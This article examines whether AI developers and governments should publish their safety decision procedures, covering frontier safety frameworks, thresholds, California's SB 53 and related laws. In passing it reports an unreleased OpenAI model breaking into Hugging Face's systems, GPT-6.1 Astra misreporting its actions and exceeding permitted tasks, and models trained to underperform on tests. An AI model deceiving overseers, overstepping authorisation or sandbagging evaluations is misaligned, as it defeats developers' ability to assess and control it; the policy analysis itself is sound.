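# Whether AI developers and governments should publish how they decide on safety measures

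## What a safety decision procedure is and what it means to publish one

A safety decision procedure is the set of rules and steps a developer or government uses to decide whether an AI model should be trained further, used by the developer's own staff or released, and which safeguards must be in place first. Companies working at or near the highest level of AI capability are called frontier developers. They have to make these decisions for each new model, and governments that review the models face the same questions. A frontier developer's safety framework is the document that sets out its procedure for severe risks.

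People disagree about whether a procedure like this should be written down and, if it is, who should read it. Publication lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. It also gives attackers, rivals and political opponents information they can use.

### Where published procedures came from

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first company framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. It credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the organisation METR. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the general form of such a policy, in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its present protections and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR expected voluntary commitments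 to fall short and did not want them to replace regulation. It reworded its passage on this point a month later, after readers worried that the text meant the opposite.

The British government asked for much the same thing in September 2023, when its Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds, according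 to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, and California law now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

### The parts of a procedure

An invented case shows how the parts fit together. A company called Millbrook is most of the way through training a model called Tern.

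Millbrook first needs a list of the harms it is deciding about. Anthropic (2023) limited version 1.0 of its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left bias and misinformation to other work. Millbrook's list includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. If Tern turns out to be very good at defrauding pensioners, the procedure won't cover that harm, and someone will have to decide what to do by other means.

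Thresholds come next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes them as pre-defined points above which a developer needs more mitigation. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the main kinds. A compute threshold counts the computing power used to train a model. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computing. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm that a developer will accept, much as aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI developers mostly lack the data on past failures that aviation regulators have, so they commonly use a capability threshold, which names something a model can do. Millbrook's threshold is that the model can guide a person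 with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon.

Testers then have to find out whether Tern can do that. Millbrook uses forty tasks that biologists wrote for it, and Tern reaches the trigger if it succeeds at twenty. (Anthropic's first policy similarly set a trigger for early signs of self-replication at a 50% success rate over a list of tasks.) The testers have to get past Tern's refusals of dangerous requests, because a model that refuses to help may still be able to, and a thief could train the refusals away.

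The timing of tests matters too. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It aimed to set the trigger a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous. If a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and grows fourfold by the next, it is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. That margin holds only if capability follows compute about as smoothly as Anthropic assumed.

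Tern solves 22 of the 40 tasks, so Millbrook must now put a set of safeguards in place. Anthropic's first policy separated the danger of possessing a model, which someone might steal, from the danger of letting people use it. Before training a model at its third safety level, Anthropic had to secure the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states would find it expensive. Before releasing one, it had to let world-class experts spend dozens of hours per topic trying to get dangerous help from the model, and the experts had to fail. Millbrook adopted both rules but requires both safeguards only before release. The experts failed to get dangerous help from Tern, but the security work is two months late.

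At Millbrook, the safety officer recommends what to do next, the chief executive decides, and the board can overrule the chief executive. (Anthropic gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of ensuring that its policy was carried out and reporting quarterly to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.) The safety officer recommends waiting. The chief executive doesn't want to wait, because a rival is about to release something comparable, and looks for an exception.

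Both early documents include a clause allowing exceptions. METR suggested that a developer might continue scaling if other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling towards imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Losing customers would not qualify under either clause. Millbrook copied Anthropic's, so its chief executive's remaining option is to use the procedure for changing the rules.

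The proposal would raise the trigger from 20 tasks to 24, on the grounds that the test is too sensitive. Tern, which solved 22, would then pass. The change could be a way to avoid the rule, but it could also be sound science. Anthropic expected that some of its tests would prove too conservative, and allowed itself to build new ones after formally updating its policy and before resuming training. Millbrook's board has to approve any change and announce it before it takes effect. The board wants an outside biologist's analysis, which will take three months. The security work will be done by then anyway, so Tern is on hold until that work is finished.

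What happened to Tern depended on a security standard, the wording of an exception and the rule for amendments. A reader who knew only Millbrook's threshold could not have predicted whether Tern would be delayed, or for how long. A company that publishes little besides its thresholds withholds much of its procedure.

### What can be public, and how public

Millbrook could publish or withhold three things: the procedure, the evidence that went into it (22 out of 40, the experts' report, the state of the security work) and the decision to wait. If it publishes the procedure and the decision but withholds the evidence, outsiders know that the trigger is 20 and that Tern came out in the spring, but they have to trust the company about everything in between. If it publishes the evidence and the decision but withholds the procedure, they see 22 out of 40 followed by a release, but can't tell whether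 22 was a lot. A company can also keep a decision private, most easily when the decision is to use a model only internally.

Some kinds of evidence are safer to publish than others. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists items ranging from the location and energy source of a developer's computing clusters to the number of weeks its testers will have. A company could sensibly publish the number of weeks and withhold the location. In 2023, Anthropic varied its disclosures by time and audience. The policy was public from the start, test results went promptly to the board and the trust, and the public would get the results after release "where possible", in some cases with a delay.

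The procedure alone can be disclosed to different degrees. A confidential filing goes to a regulator or auditor but not to the public. Redaction removes passages before publication.

| Form of the procedure | Who can read it | What an outside critic could check |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | Nobody; insiders carry it in their heads | Only the decisions themselves |
| Written but internal | Staff and board | Nothing, short of a leak |
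| Filed with a regulator or auditor | Staff, board and the recipient | Whatever the recipient chooses to report |
| Published in summary | Everyone, in outline | Whether the main steps took place |
| Published with redactions | Everyone, apart from the missing passages | Most steps, though perhaps not the disputed one |
| Published in full | Everyone | Whether the decision followed the rule, given the evidence |

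A government can also classify a document, so that disclosing it can bring legal penalties. The American review of frontier models, for example, uses a classified benchmark to determine which models it covers.

Real arrangements combine several rows. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced by AGORA) commits companies to public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments. The text does not specify who judges whether an exception applies, so in practice the company decides.

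More disclosure does not always constrain a company more. A regulator that can impose fines can do more with a confidential filing than the public can with a published document that nobody reads. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post on the sixteen signatures, complained that people focused on which companies had a plan and paid almost no attention to the contents of the existing frameworks or to whether companies were following them.

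### Secrecy and informality

Two developers can tell the public equally little about how they decide on safety measures, one because it keeps its rule secret and the other because it has no fixed rule. For example, Millbrook might have a written rule and withhold it, while its rival uses an informal procedure in which people who know the subject meet, discuss the new model and decide.

The reasons for keeping a procedure secret differ from the reasons for keeping it informal, though people often confuse them. The argument for secrecy is that readers might use the text to copy a commercial method, find the gap in the security plan or train a model to pass the forty tasks. The argument for informality is that a fixed rule may not be any good yet. The UK Government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) conceded that developers were unlikely to be able to define a set of tests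 that would reliably detect every identified risk, and it suggested that they also weigh expert forecasts and odd results from exploratory work. Weighing such evidence requires judgement. Informality also has a political motive, because critics can attack only individual decisions when there is no written rule.

Secrecy and informality also cause different problems. An auditor who sees Millbrook's secret rule can compare it with what Millbrook did. At the rival, an auditor would find some meeting notes and a decision, but no standard to judge the decision by. The Frontier Model Forum warned that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc and the trade-offs harder to weigh. However, the rival can respond to something new the same day because it has no written rule to amend.

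A fully public document can still leave its central decision to informal judgment. OpenAI's framework, in the edition that METR excerpted, rules out releasing a model with high-risk capabilities until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI's own people judge how much is sufficient. The UK Government paper offered a good test of how fixed a rule is: would several observers with the same information agree on whether a model had met the threshold? A threshold of twenty tasks out of forty easily passes this test, but "sufficiently minimized" probably does not.

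### Trust, trustworthiness and robustness

Arguments for publication rely heavily on trust. Donelan welcomed the six policies of October 2023 by claiming that openness is key to public trust in AI models, and that this trust would drive people to use them. Her claim is about the public's attitude and doesn't address whether the companies deserve that trust.

Philosophers distinguish trust from trustworthiness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the person or body being trusted. Trust is well-grounded if its object is trustworthy and justified if the truster has good evidence, so it can be justified without being well-grounded. Someone who read Millbrook's framework with care, found it sensible and was then deceived had justified trust in an untrustworthy company. According to the same entry, the more people monitor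 and constrain someone, the less they are trusting them. On that view, a published procedure that outsiders can check partly replaces trust, and it could work even for an audience that trusts nobody.

In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill breaks trustworthiness into honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability in both. She thinks it foolish to aim for more trust as such. Bernie Madoff's investors trusted him, and he defrauded them for almost two decades. The trustworthiness of a safety decision procedure therefore depends on whether the developer or government does what it said it would do and decides competently, regardless of how much the public trusts it.

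A procedure can also be robust or fragile. Its robustness is how well it keeps producing sound decisions when conditions become unfavorable, which can happen in four ways.

Gaming means passing a known test without reducing the risk it is meant to measure. Millbrook's engineers could train Tern to do badly on the forty tasks while leaving it just as dangerous on a task outside the test. Developers can also game a test when they write it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* that a company that both releases models and tests them faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy".

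Pressure comes from customers, investors, rivals and politicians, and at Millbrook it came through the chief executive. The usual defence is to take the decision away from the people who feel the pressure most. Anthropic required board approval for any change to its policy, and McCandlish accepted that this could slow the company's response to new safety concerns.

Error is an honest mistake, such as taking a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. Anthropic's safety buffer was a defence against one kind of error. Its policy also had a fallback for when a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risk.

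A surprise is a harm that nobody put on the list, and Tern's skill at fraud would be an example. Anthropic described its scheme of safety levels as "building the airplane while flying it" because the higher levels concern systems that nobody has built yet.

A procedure that guards well against one kind of failure can be vulnerable to another. A fixed numerical trigger stands up well to pressure, because a chief executive cannot easily deny that a score of 22 exceeds a limit of 20. But it is easy to game once people know it, and useless against a danger it does not measure. A panel of experts with wide discretion is hard to game and quick to notice something unusual, but easy for a determined boss to pressure.

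## What AI developers publish, and what the law lets them withhold

Millbrook had an exact trigger score for Tern. OpenAI and Google publish long documents about how they make the same kind of decision, but neither company publishes an exact trigger score. Both describe their security standards but include escape clauses. Changes to these documents get more attention than in 2023, partly because California now regulates how companies announce them.

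### Two documents at one company

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a second document to accompany the one they already had.

Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan for complying with California's AI safety law, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the risk that an AI system sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. In it, Anthropic sets out capability tiers for these risks and explains how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would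 remain its "voluntary safety policy" and would describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

Anthropic has since changed its voluntary policy considerably. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, relies on safety roadmaps and periodic risk reports, according to Anthropic's page on the policy (April 2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

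OpenAI made the same split in May 2026. It kept its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, and added a *Frontier Governance Framework*. The new document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and, in Europe, as the public summary of a longer text. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's legal document, sets a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion.

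The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also less strict about the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's strictest published rule is in the *Preparedness Framework* and covers models with "Critical" capabilities, meaning those that open up an entirely new route to severe harm. Until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards for such a model, it must "halt further development". The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its top tier for cyberattacks in almost the same way, but at that tier OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

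California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the framework OpenAI named for this purpose doesn't include the commitment to halt, which is in a separate document. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI still can't say whatever it likes about that document. But the commitment to halt is legally harder to enforce than the commitment to a changelog.

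### What the texts fix and what they leave open

The thresholds are the most concrete part of these documents, though some are much more concrete than others. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This is specific enough that biologists could debate whether a given model meets it.

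The nearest equivalent in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is a model that gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google doesn't publish the reference scenarios in the framework or put a number on "severe".

The gap in precision is wider for AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a measurable version: a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. An outsider could try to check this roughly from release dates. Google's threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and two honest people could disagree about whether a given year met it.

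Whether a model has reached a threshold depends on tests, and both companies describe this step vaguely. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds" that it sets in advance but leaves out of the published text. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment, weighing the scores with everything else it knows. The group can also ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or a review by outside experts. This discretion is sensible because an automated test may measure the wrong thing, but it also means that a reader who had the scores still couldn't work out the result.

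Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the levels it considers dangerous. When a model reaches one, Google draws up a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and that its risks are acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This has some justification, since a threshold that is set too low gives no further warning once a model has reached it. But nobody outside Google can see the original threshold or the new one.

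OpenAI lists many examples of safeguards but warns that they are not a "definitive checklist". It gives about two pages of security controls for High models and none for Critical ones. Google recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using a scale from the research organisation RAND, but allows itself to proceed if it finds its existing security adequate on other grounds, such as matching what other companies apply to similar models. For a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers, Google recommends RAND's fourth level out of five and adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

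Safety requirements for internal use vary by company and type of risk. When a model reaches one of Google's misuse thresholds, Google requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before it releases the model externally, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of employees misusing a model. For models that could accelerate AI research or evade oversight, it also reviews high-risk internal uses. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it.

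Both companies allow themselves to take rivals' weaker safeguards into account. OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google treats the weak safeguards of other public models as one of several reasons why its own release might add little risk, but it does not promise to disclose when that reason was decisive.

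OpenAI is unusually open about who makes its final safety decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outsiders may dislike leaving the decision to the person under the most commercial pressure, but they can object to the arrangement because OpenAI publishes it.

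At Google, the decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function". In April 2026, Google added a one-paragraph governance section to its framework that names no person, committee or office. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the update, calls the new capability levels and the higher security standard improvements, but says the governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgment.

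The companies also differ in what they promise to disclose afterwards. For major releases, OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying the model, but it may redact or summarise results and safeguards "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow redaction for other reasons too. The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no redaction clause. Google's disclosure section concerns governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities where that would help. Google does not commit there to publishing its test results, though it may do so elsewhere.

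### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Vague clauses like these are hard to add up. To try to do so, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each of the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores came with quotations, reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

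The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, which is what a company would score if it matched the best-scoring company on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
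| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues find the ceiling somewhat encouraging, since it is three times the median and companies could reach it without inventing anything. It also means that nearly half of the available marks are for things that no company had put in writing. The 39% ceiling for analysis is understandable, because the science of estimating the probability that a language model will help start an epidemic is not yet mature. The low governance scores are harder to excuse. Companies have known for decades how to appoint a risk officer and run an internal audit, yet the typical AI developer scored 20% on governance. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

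No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the usual categories, such as Tern's unexpected skill at fraud. Several measured their own risk against competitors' models, which the researchers warn could lower standards across the industry.

The scores have several limitations. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and measured companies against an ideal that was largely SaferAI's own. Siméon Campos co-wrote the assessment and was lead author of the earlier paper that set out that ideal. The scoring also involved subjective judgment. The scores record whether a document contains a commitment, but they are weak evidence of whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The assessment also predates OpenAI's *Frontier Governance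 Framework* and the latest version of Google's framework.

The researchers' most useful finding for the question of publication, though, doesn't depend on the weights. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They suggest that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools for a company than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

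### The two Astra decisions

In August and September 2026, OpenAI had to make two large decisions about new models. We can test the claim about prediction by considering how much of what happened a diligent reader of both of OpenAI's documents could have foreseen.

The first decision concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI said the model, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

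The reader would have expected a new edition of the *Preparedness Framework* and a halt. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was only possible that a model had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that, out of caution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

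OpenAI's actions were roughly in line with this. It paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment (a kind of training in which the model learns from rewards) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra and cyber research projects also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The 2025 text had led readers to expect a finished rewrite by about that time.

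On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

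A reader of the framework could have predicted the sequence fairly well. It pointed to a stop, then stronger safeguards, then possibly a release, since OpenAI had never ruled out releasing a Critical model with sufficient protection. The reader would have overestimated the extent of the stop, because "halt further development" sounds like all development, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. OpenAI may have already specified its Critical safeguards internally, in which case the rule did not require any halt. Outsiders could not know, because the rule depends on whether OpenAI has specified those safeguards but does not require it to publish them. The reader also could not have predicted which safeguards would be enough, or that the process would take weeks rather than months.

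The second decision, which OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

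OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Deceiving users is not on the list, but an appendix covers "misaligned" models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The appendix lists five claims that could show such a model to be safe enough. One is that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception or scheming, and another is that it consistently follows instructions. Lying to a user or trying to escape a container would count against the model.

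OpenAI says that one or more of the five claims can be enough, and these include good monitoring of the model and restrictions on what it can access. A somewhat deceptive model under close supervision could therefore pass. The appendix doesn't give a number for how much deception is too much, and OpenAI describes its examples as illustrative. The framework also concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, which is far more serious than an assistant overstating how much of a task it has finished. The decision may well have fallen outside the framework altogether, with OpenAI applying some other standard for products it releases to users. Jain said that the company's bar is particularly high for those products, and that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

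On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify this. It gave a fuller account on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By then OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It said that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gets broader access. Someone who had read this account in September would have found the shelving unsurprising, but OpenAI published it seven weeks afterwards.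 Even in November, OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations.

OpenAI's second decision was stricter than its rulebook required, but the same loose wording would also have permitted a release. If OpenAI had decided that monitoring made up for the deception and launched the model in October, a reader with both documents could not have identified a clause that the launch violated.

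### What must be public, and what may stay hidden

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, an earlier California bill to regulate frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and then convened a working group to consider alternatives (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 53 passed the state Senate by 37 votes to none.

Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other topics, the company's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its internal governance, and the risks of using its own models in-house. The law does not specify where a company's thresholds should be. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the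 new text and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and outsiders' role in them. This duty begins with deployment, so no report was due on GPT-6.1 Astra. The public knows about that model's failings because OpenAI disclosed them.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Developers also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot get them through records requests. Maginative's *Anthropic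 backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* said the bill's requirements "aren't exactly groundbreaking", since most frontier companies already did versions of them. The confidential filings on internal use have the least precedent in what the companies published voluntarily.

The rules on redaction are stricter than those the companies had written for themselves. A developer may remove passages from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. OpenAI's own clause uses an open-ended "such as" and includes neither duty.

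A developer needs to redact only what it has written down. If a company names the committee that approves releases and then blacks out the name, SB 53 requires it to explain the redaction. If it instead writes "the appropriate governance function", as Google does in its framework, it has no redaction to explain. Because the law has precise rules for deleting a detail and much looser ones for leaving it out from the start, a developer can keep something private more easily by being vague.

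Vagueness also reduces the legal risk, because it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to use holistic judgment. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework remains unclear. For a company just large enough to fall under the main rules, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

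New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have let developers redact the public copy of their safety protocol while giving the attorney general nearly the full text on request. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. New York gives developers less time to report a safety incident (72 hours) and sets higher fines for repeat violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

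Illinois's SB 315 is a similar measure. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, described it as one of the "recent and pending" state laws that OpenAI wanted Congress to build on.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A company can show that it meets these duties by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, and may redact the reports only where national security law requires it. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The summaries may leave out anything that would weaken the company's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

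| Regime | Public | Authority only | Grounds for withholding from the public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; report with each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws; the developer must explain redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Framework, on the Californian pattern | Incident reports within 72 hours | Broadly as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
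| EU, Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary for managing systemic risk | Full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

The European fines are far larger. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. The fines apply to breaches of the AI Act itself, because the Code is voluntary and a company may try to prove compliance in some other way.

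OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has to satisfy both the Californian and EU systems. In California it is the framework itself, while in the EU it is a summary of a longer framework that the AI Office can read and the public can't. OpenAI doesn't have to show where the summary leaves something out, so a reader can't tell whether a missing detail, such as a pass mark for a test, is in the longer text or doesn't exist.

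A company can also meet a legal duty to have a framework without much thought. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the European Code, with ready-made wording and placeholders. METR put it in the public domain and cautioned that it may not fully comply with the Code and is not necessarily METR's idea of a good framework. The text helps small companies that have never written a framework, but outsiders can infer less from the existence of a well-organised framework than they could in 2023, when a company had to work out the contents for itself.

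### How much detail to ask for

Lawmakers could close the gap between redaction and vagueness by demanding more specific frameworks. California has not yet settled how specific they must be. *Trust but Verify* (10 November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Others are which companies to cover and how to sort through incident reports.

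Singer and his co-authors defend SB 53's basic approach. They argue that governments face a dilemma, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and acting too late may leave people unprotected. The law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. On that reasoning, a legislature shouldn't write the thresholds itself. But the claims have to be specific enough to check. An official can more easily verify whether OpenAI's self-improvement threshold has been met than whether progress has "substantially" accelerated.

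The Carnegie report also recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. They now see the law closely from within government and AI companies, and some of them have an interest in how demanding it becomes.

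Both companies want a federal law and have outlined what it should contain. In 2025, Anthropic proposed that Congress require the largest developers to publish a framework, make it an explicit violation to lie about complying with it, and set minimum standards that don't lock in particular technical methods. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes building a national framework on the emerging consensus in state laws and strengthening CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models. That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act.

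Congress could also weaken the state rules by passing a federal law that overrides them. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime is at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposals, and only for the functions that the federal government takes over. In November the Carnegie report still described Washington as grappling with these questions, and expressed hope that California's experience would supply some evidence.

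## The United States government's unpublished review of frontier models

While Congress argued over a federal law, the Trump administration wrote its own procedure for reviewing frontier models. It finished the procedure by 1 August 2026 and showed it to some of the companies concerned, but had not published it by mid-October. The order that called for the procedure is public, so outsiders can reconstruct much of it. For the rest, they have press reports and two cases from June in which the government intervened in a model's release before it had finished writing its rules.

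### What the executive order lays down

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns defending computer systems against hackers. One short section, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a test and design a framework around it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the deadline as 1 August.

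Suppose Millbrook wants to take part with Tern. It first asks the government whether Tern is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model that falls under the review. The answer depends on a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. Tern met Millbrook's own trigger because it could help someone make a biological weapon, but that ability does not affect the answer, so the order does not cover Tern if it is mediocre at hacking.

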